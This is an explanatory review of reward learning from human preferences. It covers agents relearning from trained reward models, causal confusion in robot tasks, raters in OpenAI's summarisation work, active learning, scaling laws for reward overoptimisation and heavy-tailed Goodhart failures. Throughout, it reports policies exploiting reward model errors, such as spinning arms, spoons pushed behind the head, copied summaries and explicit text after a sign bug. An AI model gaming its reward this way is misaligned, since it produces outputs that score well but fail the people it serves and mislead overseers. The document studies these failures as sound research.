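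The likely cause is the mix of clips. A sampler that practises for longer is already running well when the program labels most of its clips, so nearly all of them earn high true reward. With one million steps of practice, the clips covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. A new agent starts by flailing, and clips of mostly good running contain little information about how a robot gets from flailing to running. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. The pattern isn't universal, since extra sampler practice didn't hurt the relearners in a small grid world.

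If the hypothesis is right, some ways of using fewer labels make a reward model harder to reuse. UBP2, for example, favours pairs with high predicted reward, which is sensible when the aim is to train one good agent quickly. McKinney and colleagues chose their pairs at random, so their results don't show whether targeted selection makes relearning worse.

The design of the reward model mattered in another experiment, called "stay inside". The agent moved on a 20-by-20 grid, divided across the middle by a wall with a gap two cells wide, and earned reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers spent most of their time there, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little about the outside room. When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse, with close to zero reward. When the reward model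 averaged the outputs of five networks, every relearner at least matched its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five.

Averaging helped because a single network sometimes gives a very high reward to a place it has no data about. If one network scores an outside cell at 20 and the other four score it at 0, the average is 4, and an agent that can get 10 inside has no reason to leave. The team calculated each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so the calculation included every falsely high score, even those that an agent learning by trial and error might never find. McKinney and colleagues warn that the choices that helped in these small experiments may not help on larger tasks.

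### Why the original agent hides the fault

Research on learned rewards has mostly reported how well the sampler performs. This is a weak test of the reward model, because the sampler never has to learn the task using only the final version. It learned its early skills from earlier versions, and by the end it mostly visits situations that the labels cover. In the grid world, a sampler that stays inside gets the same result even if the model's scores for the outside room are badly wrong. A new agent starts with random behaviour and takes its own route, so it may reach the places where the scores are badly wrong.

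McKinney and colleagues argue that a method which passes only the sampler test has learned at most a policy, not a reward function, with the reward model serving as an aid to training. This may be good enough for a developer who wants one agent in one fixed environment, since they can keep the agent and discard the reward model. But it isn't good enough for training a different agent, and it should also worry a developer who keeps training the same agent after the labels have run out.

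Retraining is a fairly easy test by this field's standards, since it takes computing time but no new comparisons. In a simulator, researchers can use the true reward to score the result. Outside a simulator, people have to judge the new agent, but only on its final behaviour.

### Features that accompany success

Accuracy on held-out comparisons can miss the same fault. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that predicted preferences almost perfectly but produced terrible policies, a failure they call reward misidentification. A common cause is causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that correlate with success in the training data but don't cause it.

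| Simulated task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons. In all three tasks it scored the worse policy above the one trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward rather than the learning algorithm. This check matters because an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

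The feeding robot shows that a nearly perfect score can hide a large error. Let $y$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it contains a term like $-|y|$. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, where $-|y|$ and $y$ are equal, and the model learned something close to $y$. As the spoon moves from 10 centimetres in front of the mouth to the mouth itself, both versions rise from −10 to 0. If it continues another 10 centimetres, the true term falls back to −10 while the learned one rises to +10. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

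In the reaching task, the true reward does not depend on joint speed. But fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model gave speed a small positive weight. The new agent folded its arm and spun. It could reach speeds far outside the range in the data, so even a small weight gave spinning a higher learned reward than reaching the target. No held-out comparison showed an arm spinning that fast, so the accuracy test did not reveal the mistake.

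Deleting irrelevant inputs such as joint speed from the reward model greatly improved the reaching robot. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused an input it needed. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so a reward model can need information that the agent doesn't.

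Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. The larger set added less variety than these totals suggest, because the team formed every possible pair from a set of recorded attempts. The 780 comparisons came from 40 attempts and the 52,326 from 324. More pairings of the same attempts can't teach the model about a spoon behind the head if hardly any attempt put it there.

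When one simulated rater mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high but the policies trained on them became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the training data, much as the KL penalty does for language models. Performance fell further because the agent could also exploit the network that estimated the penalty.

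The team collected all its comparisons before training the agents, so no rater could mark the arm down when it started to spin. The team expects repeated or active labelling to fix some of these failures. Such labelling would correct the errors one agent finds, but the Atari results give reason to doubt that it would correct those a different agent might find later.

### Asking for the reason as well as the choice

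Another way to deal with causal confusion is to collect more information with each comparison. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who wants a robot to fetch a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the rater chooses a large red box over a small blue one. The labels fit a preference for either red boxes or large ones, and a short reason, such as "because the box is large", identifies which preference the rater had.

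Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a fixed language model to turn the task description into a list of numbers $\theta$ and the reason into another list $\psi$. A trainable network turns the robot's behaviour into a third list, $\phi$, and the reward is the product $\phi \cdot \theta$. ReCouPLe then splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel, \qquad r = \phi_\parallel \cdot \theta + \phi_\perp \cdot \theta$$

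Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the $\phi_\parallel$ term alone, so the stated reason has to explain the choice. In the version that did best on the test below, training also penalises any difference between the two clips in the $\phi_\perp$ term, which should capture colour. A further penalty stops the $\phi_\parallel$ term from making up the whole reward.

A simulated arm had to pick or place the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The team then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still ranked the right behaviour higher.

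| Training data | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons, each task separately | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| No reasons, both tasks together | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons on a quarter of pairs | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Reasons on all pairs | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Hwang and colleagues compare the 78.3% with the 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing. The 60.0% is a fairer baseline because that model, like ReCouPLe, learned from both tasks together, and colour was correlated with preference in opposite directions in the two tasks. Training on more varied tasks gave some of the same benefit as adding reasons. With four training tasks, the model without reasons reached 70.7% on picking, not far below the 77.3% with them.

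In this setting, reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed by roughly a factor of ten. On picking, 200 comparisons per task with reasons gave 73.3% accuracy, while 2,000 without reasons gave 69.3%. On placing, 200 with reasons gave 74.7%, and 2,000 without gave 76.7%.

A reward model that is more accurate after a colour swap could still fail in the way seen in Atari. Hwang and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards, and these succeeded more often than policies trained without reasons. But the policies learned from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour scored by the reward model, so, unlike the Atari agents, they couldn't search for new behaviour with falsely high scores.

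The paper doesn't measure how much time or effort it takes a rater to give a reason. It warns only that asking for one with every comparison could be "prohibitively expensive" for large datasets, which is why the result with a quarter of the reasons matters. If the ten-to-one ratio held, collecting reasons would save the developer rater time as long as giving a reason took less than nine times as long as making the comparison. For a four-second comparison, that allows up to 36 seconds, enough to type a sentence.

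In these experiments, a program supplied the reasons instead of human raters. It attached the same reason, that the cube is larger, to every pair, so a developer who already knew that could have written it once. Rewording the reason in 16 ways raised accuracy on picking from 82.0% to 86.7%. In a harder test with varied reasons, also generated by a program, the model was 66.3% accurate on a task it had never trained on, compared with 54.7% without reasons. People's reasons would probably be less reliable than the program's, since people can be vague or leave out part of why they chose as they did. ReCouPLe would then tie the reward to the wrong feature, or to only one of several that mattered.

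## Summaries of Reddit posts, and a failed attempt to need fewer comparisons

A summary has no true reward to check against, so people both label the training data and judge the finished system. If they use the same shortcut both times, they can rate the system highly even when its summaries are poor. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, in an early attempt to train a language model on human preferences.

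### Five thousand labels for style, 60,000 for summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with a version of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Raters read a short passage and picked the best of four continuations. Offering four options gets more out of the time a rater spends reading the passage, and each choice yields three comparisons, because the winner beat three rivals. The Bradley-Terry formula extends easily to this case:

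$$\text{chance that a person picks } y_b = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)} + e^{r(x,y_3)}}$$

In two of the tasks, the model had to continue an excerpt from a book in a given style, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. For each task, 5,000 labels were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. They split almost evenly between models trained on 5,000 labels and models trained on 20,000. The team could also collect every label in advance, on the original model's output, without losing quality. GPT-2 had probably learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The paper cites earlier work in which a language model learned to recognise positive text from very few labelled examples.

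Summaries needed far more labels and turned out worse. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for Reddit posts and 60,000 for news articles, but the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Gleave and Irving later wrote that the model had simply learned to copy the opening sentences. That is slightly unfair, because the model began its summary with the first three words of the text for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with "hi" or something similar. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers", but admitted that the original model skipped such openings too, so the reward model may have learned only to favour copying.

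Copying had one real advantage. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on 60,000 labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on 60,000 labels only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

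The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated sentences, while copied sentences were usually accurate. Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which accuracy can't explain. They liked the first three sentences of the source even better, preferring them to the summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. Selecting those sentences requires no labels.

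### What the raters were checking

The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A rater can see at a glance whether a sentence is copied from the source, so checking for copies is a fast way to look for errors. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the work, acknowledges that the raters' preferences "did not always match our own". The agreement rates also suggest that the raters shared a standard that the researchers didn't, although the margins of error are wide. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, where guessing gives 25%, two researchers agreed 61% of the time and two raters 46%, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time.

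More labels from the same raters would have reinforced what the model had already learned from them, and the results don't show a clear benefit from adding labels. The model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 15,000 for 79% of Reddit posts, but beat the one trained on 30,000 for only 40%. These were single training runs, so chance may account for some of the difference. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was the limiting factor.

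They partly blamed the need for quick labels, which arose because the system collected them online, on the policy's latest outputs. By the time quality checks caught a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that rater's answers. For summaries, the model trained on online labels beat one trained on offline labels about two-thirds of the time. But the team thought labelling in large batches would keep most of this benefit and leave time to check the work.

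In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, but training still pushed the policy to write natural language. Raters on the style task had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, since the raters were the people reading its output.

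### Checking the raters

A second OpenAI team, with several of the same members, put much more effort into its raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and used what they learned to write instructions. They then hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and gave them paid training that showed which summaries the researchers had chosen and why. They kept only the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team paid by the hour, so raters did not earn more by rushing.

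The procedure also made the copying shortcut harder to use. Before seeing the post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. The rater then marked a preference on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of the questions came from a pool that all raters answered, so the team could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. The team included the same kind of test pair in most batches, a human-written summary against one from a standard model, to detect drifting standards. It also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest raters.

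Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of pairs that both groups judged, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Across the whole training set, raters and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from difficult pairs. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters comparing two summaries by the same trained policy to about 85% for the best raters on easier pairs. When researchers discussed a pair first, they agreed about 95% of the time.

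Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team usually collected only one, because it preferred more pairs to cleaner labels. Its attempts to clean the data afterwards generally reduced the reward model's accuracy. Labels that raters gave with low confidence improved the model less than confident ones, but leaving them out was worse than keeping them. Dropping the raters with poorer agreement didn't help either. Even doubtful labels seem to be worth keeping when they come from raters with this much training.

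### What 64,832 comparisons bought

Raters compared the models' summaries with those Reddit users had added to their own posts, a weaker benchmark than the label "human-written" suggests. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The figure was roughly 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, but its summaries were longer than the human ones and raters tended to like longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the figure to about 65%.

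Careful rating doesn't account for all of the improvement over 2019. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from a policy already trained on human-written summaries. In the 2019 experiments, starting that way reduced the copying of whole sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even with the hurried labels. Nobody trained the 2020 models on 2019-quality labels, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from better rating.

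The careful labeling took "thousands of labeler hours", which is consistent with Gleave and Irving's figure of five minutes per comparison, since 64,832 comparisons at that rate would take about 5,400 hours. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so eight times as many labels added a little over three points. Doubling the size of the model added 1.8 points without any more labels.

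### Pushing the policy too far

A more accurate reward model still failed when policies were optimised too heavily against it. The team trained several policies against an earlier version of its reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare their summaries with the human-written ones. With a strong penalty, and so little optimisation, the summaries improved. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted further improvement while raters liked the summaries less and less, until its predictions became anti-correlated with their preferences. One of the policies in this range had reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 18 and 14 for the two final policies, which were trained with a penalty strong enough to prevent this.

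Tests of the final reward models found errors that a policy could exploit. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the improved version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger model did so less than two-thirds of the time. In 42% of cases, the larger model also preferred a post's title written twice to the title written once. The smaller model favored summaries that ended with "What should I do?" Even in a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, it chose the version with that ending about two-thirds of the time. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many of the people who wrote them presumably wanted advice, so the model may have learned to favor the question because it usually accompanied a good summary.

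### Choosing 4,096 labels from a pool

Pretraining had made it possible to teach summarising with tens of thousands of labels, but producing that many would still take one person years. The 2019 paper had noted that labelling in batches would suit active learning. Geoffrey Irving, one of its authors, later tested active learning with Adam Gleave on the 2020 comparisons.

They used pool-based active learning, in which the learner chooses from a fixed collection of unlabelled items. The pool was 92,858 comparisons that people had already judged, with the answers hidden. The learner could reveal 4,096 of them, or 4.4%. At each step the software drew 16 comparisons at random, ranked them by some rule and revealed the answer to the top one. This setup uses real human answers but needs no new labels, so researchers can rerun it as often as they like.

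The reward models began as copies of one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. In each copy, Gleave and Irving replaced the final layer with a new one that started from random values, then trained the whole network. Each copy also ignored a random half of the comparisons and counted the other half twice. These were the only two sources of difference between the members of the ensemble. The experiment compared three selection rules with random choice:

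| Rule | Which of the 16 comparisons it selects |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | The one whose predicted odds are closest to even |
| Thompson sampling | The one with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member |
| Maximum variance | The one on which the members' predictions differ most |
| Random choice | Any of them |

Maximum variance is essentially the 2017 robot and Atari rule. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it should pass over pairs that simply divide people.

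None of the three rules led to significantly better accuracy than random choice, on either Reddit comparisons or the news articles, with a budget of either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving ran each rule five times.

This result is stronger evidence against a large saving in labels than against a smaller one that would still be useful. If the 2020 scaling result applied here, a rule that made each label as useful as two would raise accuracy by only about one point. When Gleave and Irving trained the same size of model on the whole pool, accuracy over five runs was 61.8%, plus or minus three points. If the selection runs varied as much, the experiment could have missed a rule that halved the number of labels needed, which would save one person two years of work on a 100,000-comparison project. Doubling the labels may help more when there are few of them, which would make such a gain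 easier to detect.

### Disagreement and error

A selection rule can fail because it measures uncertainty badly, uses a good measure badly, or has to select from comparisons that are all about equally informative. To test the first possibility, Gleave and Irving needed to know the correct odds for each comparison, which human labels don't provide. They trained a model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the correct odds. If the model gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, it chose that summary 70% of the time. They then trained ensembles on a sample of these choices.

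When the labeller's probabilities are known, label noise can be separated from the ensemble's error. If the labeller prefers one summary 70% of the time, an ensemble that predicts 70% is correct, even though 30% of the labels will favour the other summary. Gleave and Irving measured error as the KL divergence between the labeller's probabilities and the ensemble's, then checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the error was largest. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

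The correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42, disagreement predicted error only weakly, accounting for about 13% of the variation in the error ranking (0.36 squared). If the two rankings are related as two bell-curve variables would be, the comparison with the most disagreement among 16 would rank, on average, at roughly the 68th percentile for error. A random pick would average the 50th percentile, and a perfect measure would average the 94th.

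In Gleave and Irving's breakdown by dataset, the best figure came from the news articles, which the ensembles hadn't trained on. Disagreement may therefore be slightly more informative on unfamiliar inputs, where a developer most needs a warning.

The test is also limited because the known labeller was a poor imitation of a person. Gleave and Irving's models trained on the full dataset agreed with human labels only 59% to 66% of the time, depending on model size and test set. If the labeller had learned to score longer summaries higher, for example, an ensemble that made the same mistake would have counted as correct. The experiment measured whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where it departs from another model, and disagreement might be a weaker sign of where it departs from people.

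### Why the rules may have failed

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because of noise. The amount of noise in this dataset varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to hide any uncertainty that more data could remove. The accuracy figures suggest that noisy pairs are common. If a model is right 62% of the time and is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right, then it gives the summary it rates higher an average probability of about 62%. Gleave and Irving's 417-million-parameter model was fairly well calibrated, so even after training on the whole pool it must have rated many pairs as close to even. A rule that picks the most even of 16 such pairs may often select ones whose labels are little better than random.

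Noise alone shouldn't make the maximum-variance rule fail. It more likely failed because the ensemble members were similar to one another, since they all started from the same pretrained model and trained on only a few thousand labels. The networks in the 2017 ensembles were trained from scratch, not from a shared pretrained model.

The results with larger ensembles support this account. Variance should be estimated much better from 42 predictions than from three, yet the correlation only reached 0.36, so imprecise measurement can't be the main problem. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, but running thousands of language models would probably cost more than the labels it saved. They suggest imitating a large ensemble with less computation, or pretraining several smaller models separately.

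If they are right, two ways of saving labels conflict. Pretraining saves labels because the reward model stays close to the pretrained model, but this also makes the ensemble members too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty. Gleave and Irving present this as a conjecture. They did not test it directly by training an ensemble from separately pretrained models, though later experiments on ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation did train such ensembles.

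The problem could also be how the uncertainty estimates were used. Gleave and Irving think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the maximum-variance rule had worked in 2017. That is weak support, since the rule helped in some of that year's tasks and hurt in others.

The pool of comparisons may also have lacked variety. The posts covered a narrow range, so a random sample of 4,096 may already have represented them well. The summaries were limited too. In the 2020 team's breakdown, more than half of the comparisons involved only human-written summaries and the output of two early models. The team chose which summaries to compare based on what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. A learner restricted to these pairs can't get a comparison that uses a new summary, even if that summary would expose a mistake in the reward model. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that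 generating new pairs might have worked better, and a later project at Google DeepMind had more success by choosing among freshly generated answers.

A fixed pool of comparisons also leaves out the outputs that matter most during training. The experiment measured accuracy on existing comparisons and never trained a policy, so it couldn't show whether a selection rule helps a reward model stay accurate when a policy is optimised against it.

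## How far a reward model can be optimised before quality falls

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation team found that human ratings fell when it optimised policies too far against the reward model, but it could pay for ratings of only a few policies. Plotting the full curve of quality against optimisation takes many measurements, and each measurement needs many labels because the differences in quality are small. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of the human raters. This let them measure the fall in quality closely enough to fit formulas to it.

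They treat the fall as a case of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is the reward model's score, which becomes a target when training maximises it.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and models of InstructGPT. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. For each pair of answers, a program marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The team made 100,000 of these comparisons, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the gold score of the policy's answers, which took only computing time.

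The experiments used two optimisation methods, ordinary reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. It doesn't change the policy, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about a pothole highest. The gold model gave that answer 0.55, more than it gave the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is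 that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people really want.

### The two curves

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, written $d$. For best-of-n, the divergence follows directly from n:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Logarithms here are natural ones. If $R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy, the curves that fitted best were:

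$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Each method has its own values, which also depend on the proxy. The peak of a curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peaks are at:

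$$d_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-n. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape. Quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
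| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |

With these values, 16 answers per prompt already give about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. Quality falls slowly after the peak because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. It would take about 200 billion answers per prompt to bring quality back to where it started.

Reinforcement learning can go much further than best-of-n sampling, because every step builds on the one before. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The peak is also more sensitive to the reward model's quality. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the peak is at a divergence of 20. A better reward model that lowers $\beta$ by a tenth moves the peak to 35, an increase of about 74%, compared with only 23% in the best-of-n example. A developer who estimates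 $\beta$ slightly wrong could therefore stop reinforcement learning far too early or too late.

KL divergences aren't directly comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL to reach the same gain or loss. The final summarisation policies of 2020 had divergences of 14 and 18, which best-of-n would need about 3 million and 180 million answers per prompt to reach. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

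The best-of-n formula has better evidence behind it than the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that it still fitted. They made no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning, and that formula can't be right near the starting point, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

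With larger proxies, $\beta$ fell smoothly and the peaks rose. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but it didn't exploit the proxy more. The two peaked at almost the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this result and points out that these were the only two policy sizes tested. It would be risky to assume the same for a policy a hundred times as large.

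### What more labels bought

More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other results inside OpenAI, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

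The threshold can't be universal, since PEBBLE taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. InstructGPT's prompts cover many kinds of task, and a reward model for all of them has more to learn. If a similar threshold applied to summaries, it would help explain why no selection rule beat random choice in Gleave and Irving's runs with 1,024 labels.

A proxy trained on few labels also gets few training updates, so the team tested whether the lack of updates was really what was limiting performance by training some proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. A model that always predicts even odds has a loss of 0.693.

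| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Training on four times as many different comparisons made a large difference to the gold score after optimisation, but the extra passes over the same comparisons made none. Reusing old labels therefore can't replace collecting new ones, at least near the threshold, where the team ran this test.

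Buying labels in rounds should help more than buying them all at the start. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

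With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and a total distance of 4.5, one round gives a true score of 1.8, two rounds give 3.0 and four give 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the score, but if every round needs as many labels as the first, each doubling requires twice as many new labels as the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes gains that shrink with successive rounds. Gao and colleagues derived their formula from the single-round results and did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

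### A penalty that works like stopping early

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could achieve without a penalty by stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

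If this holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from going past the peak in quality but can't raise that peak. The developer also has to pay for human ratings during optimisation to find the peak, because the proxy score keeps rising past it.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even their runs without the penalty had some restraint, because the training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows its drift from the starting point. They didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

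### Why the true score falls at all

Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. Then the expected true score of an answer with proxy score $s$ is:

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 is worth 2 on average, and one with a proxy score of 6 is worth 3. The proxy overstates quality by a factor of two, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so more optimisation would always help under this kind of error.

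The measured curves turned downwards, so the proxies must have had errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns that length is good. Once the policy writes answers longer than any the proxy was trained on, extra length still raises the score but stops improving quality. They link ordinary noise to $\alpha$ and these failures to $\beta$. This fits the fall in $\beta$ for larger proxies, but it is an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately.

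They also caution against extending the curves to more capable systems. Their policies couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and a policy that could might not follow the same formulas.

### Rare errors that dominate

Optimisation exploits a reward model's mistakes, so the frequency of very large errors can matter more than the average error. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, where a few of them can outweigh all the other values.

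*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it. It does this by giving a normal answer nearly every time and, very rarely, a bad answer that scores extremely high.

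An example shows why this requires so little change to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's answers score above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ in a heavy-tailed case and $e^{-x}$ in a light-tailed one. The new policy gives these answers more often, raising the average reward by at least 10 points in each row of the table.

| Answers that become more common | New frequency | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
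|---|---|---|---|
| Those scoring above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Those scoring above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can get the same reward with less divergence by aiming for rarer and more extreme answers, and the divergence it needs shrinks towards zero. In the light-tailed case, the divergence needed stays at about 10. The penalty still gives some protection in that case, because a policy can't get a large reward without a large divergence.

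If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves the policy without bound. The proofs don't show that training would find the bad policies in the heavy-tailed case, since other kinds of policy also score highly. A developer can rule out this particular failure by capping the reward, but a cap hides real differences when some outcomes are much better than others.

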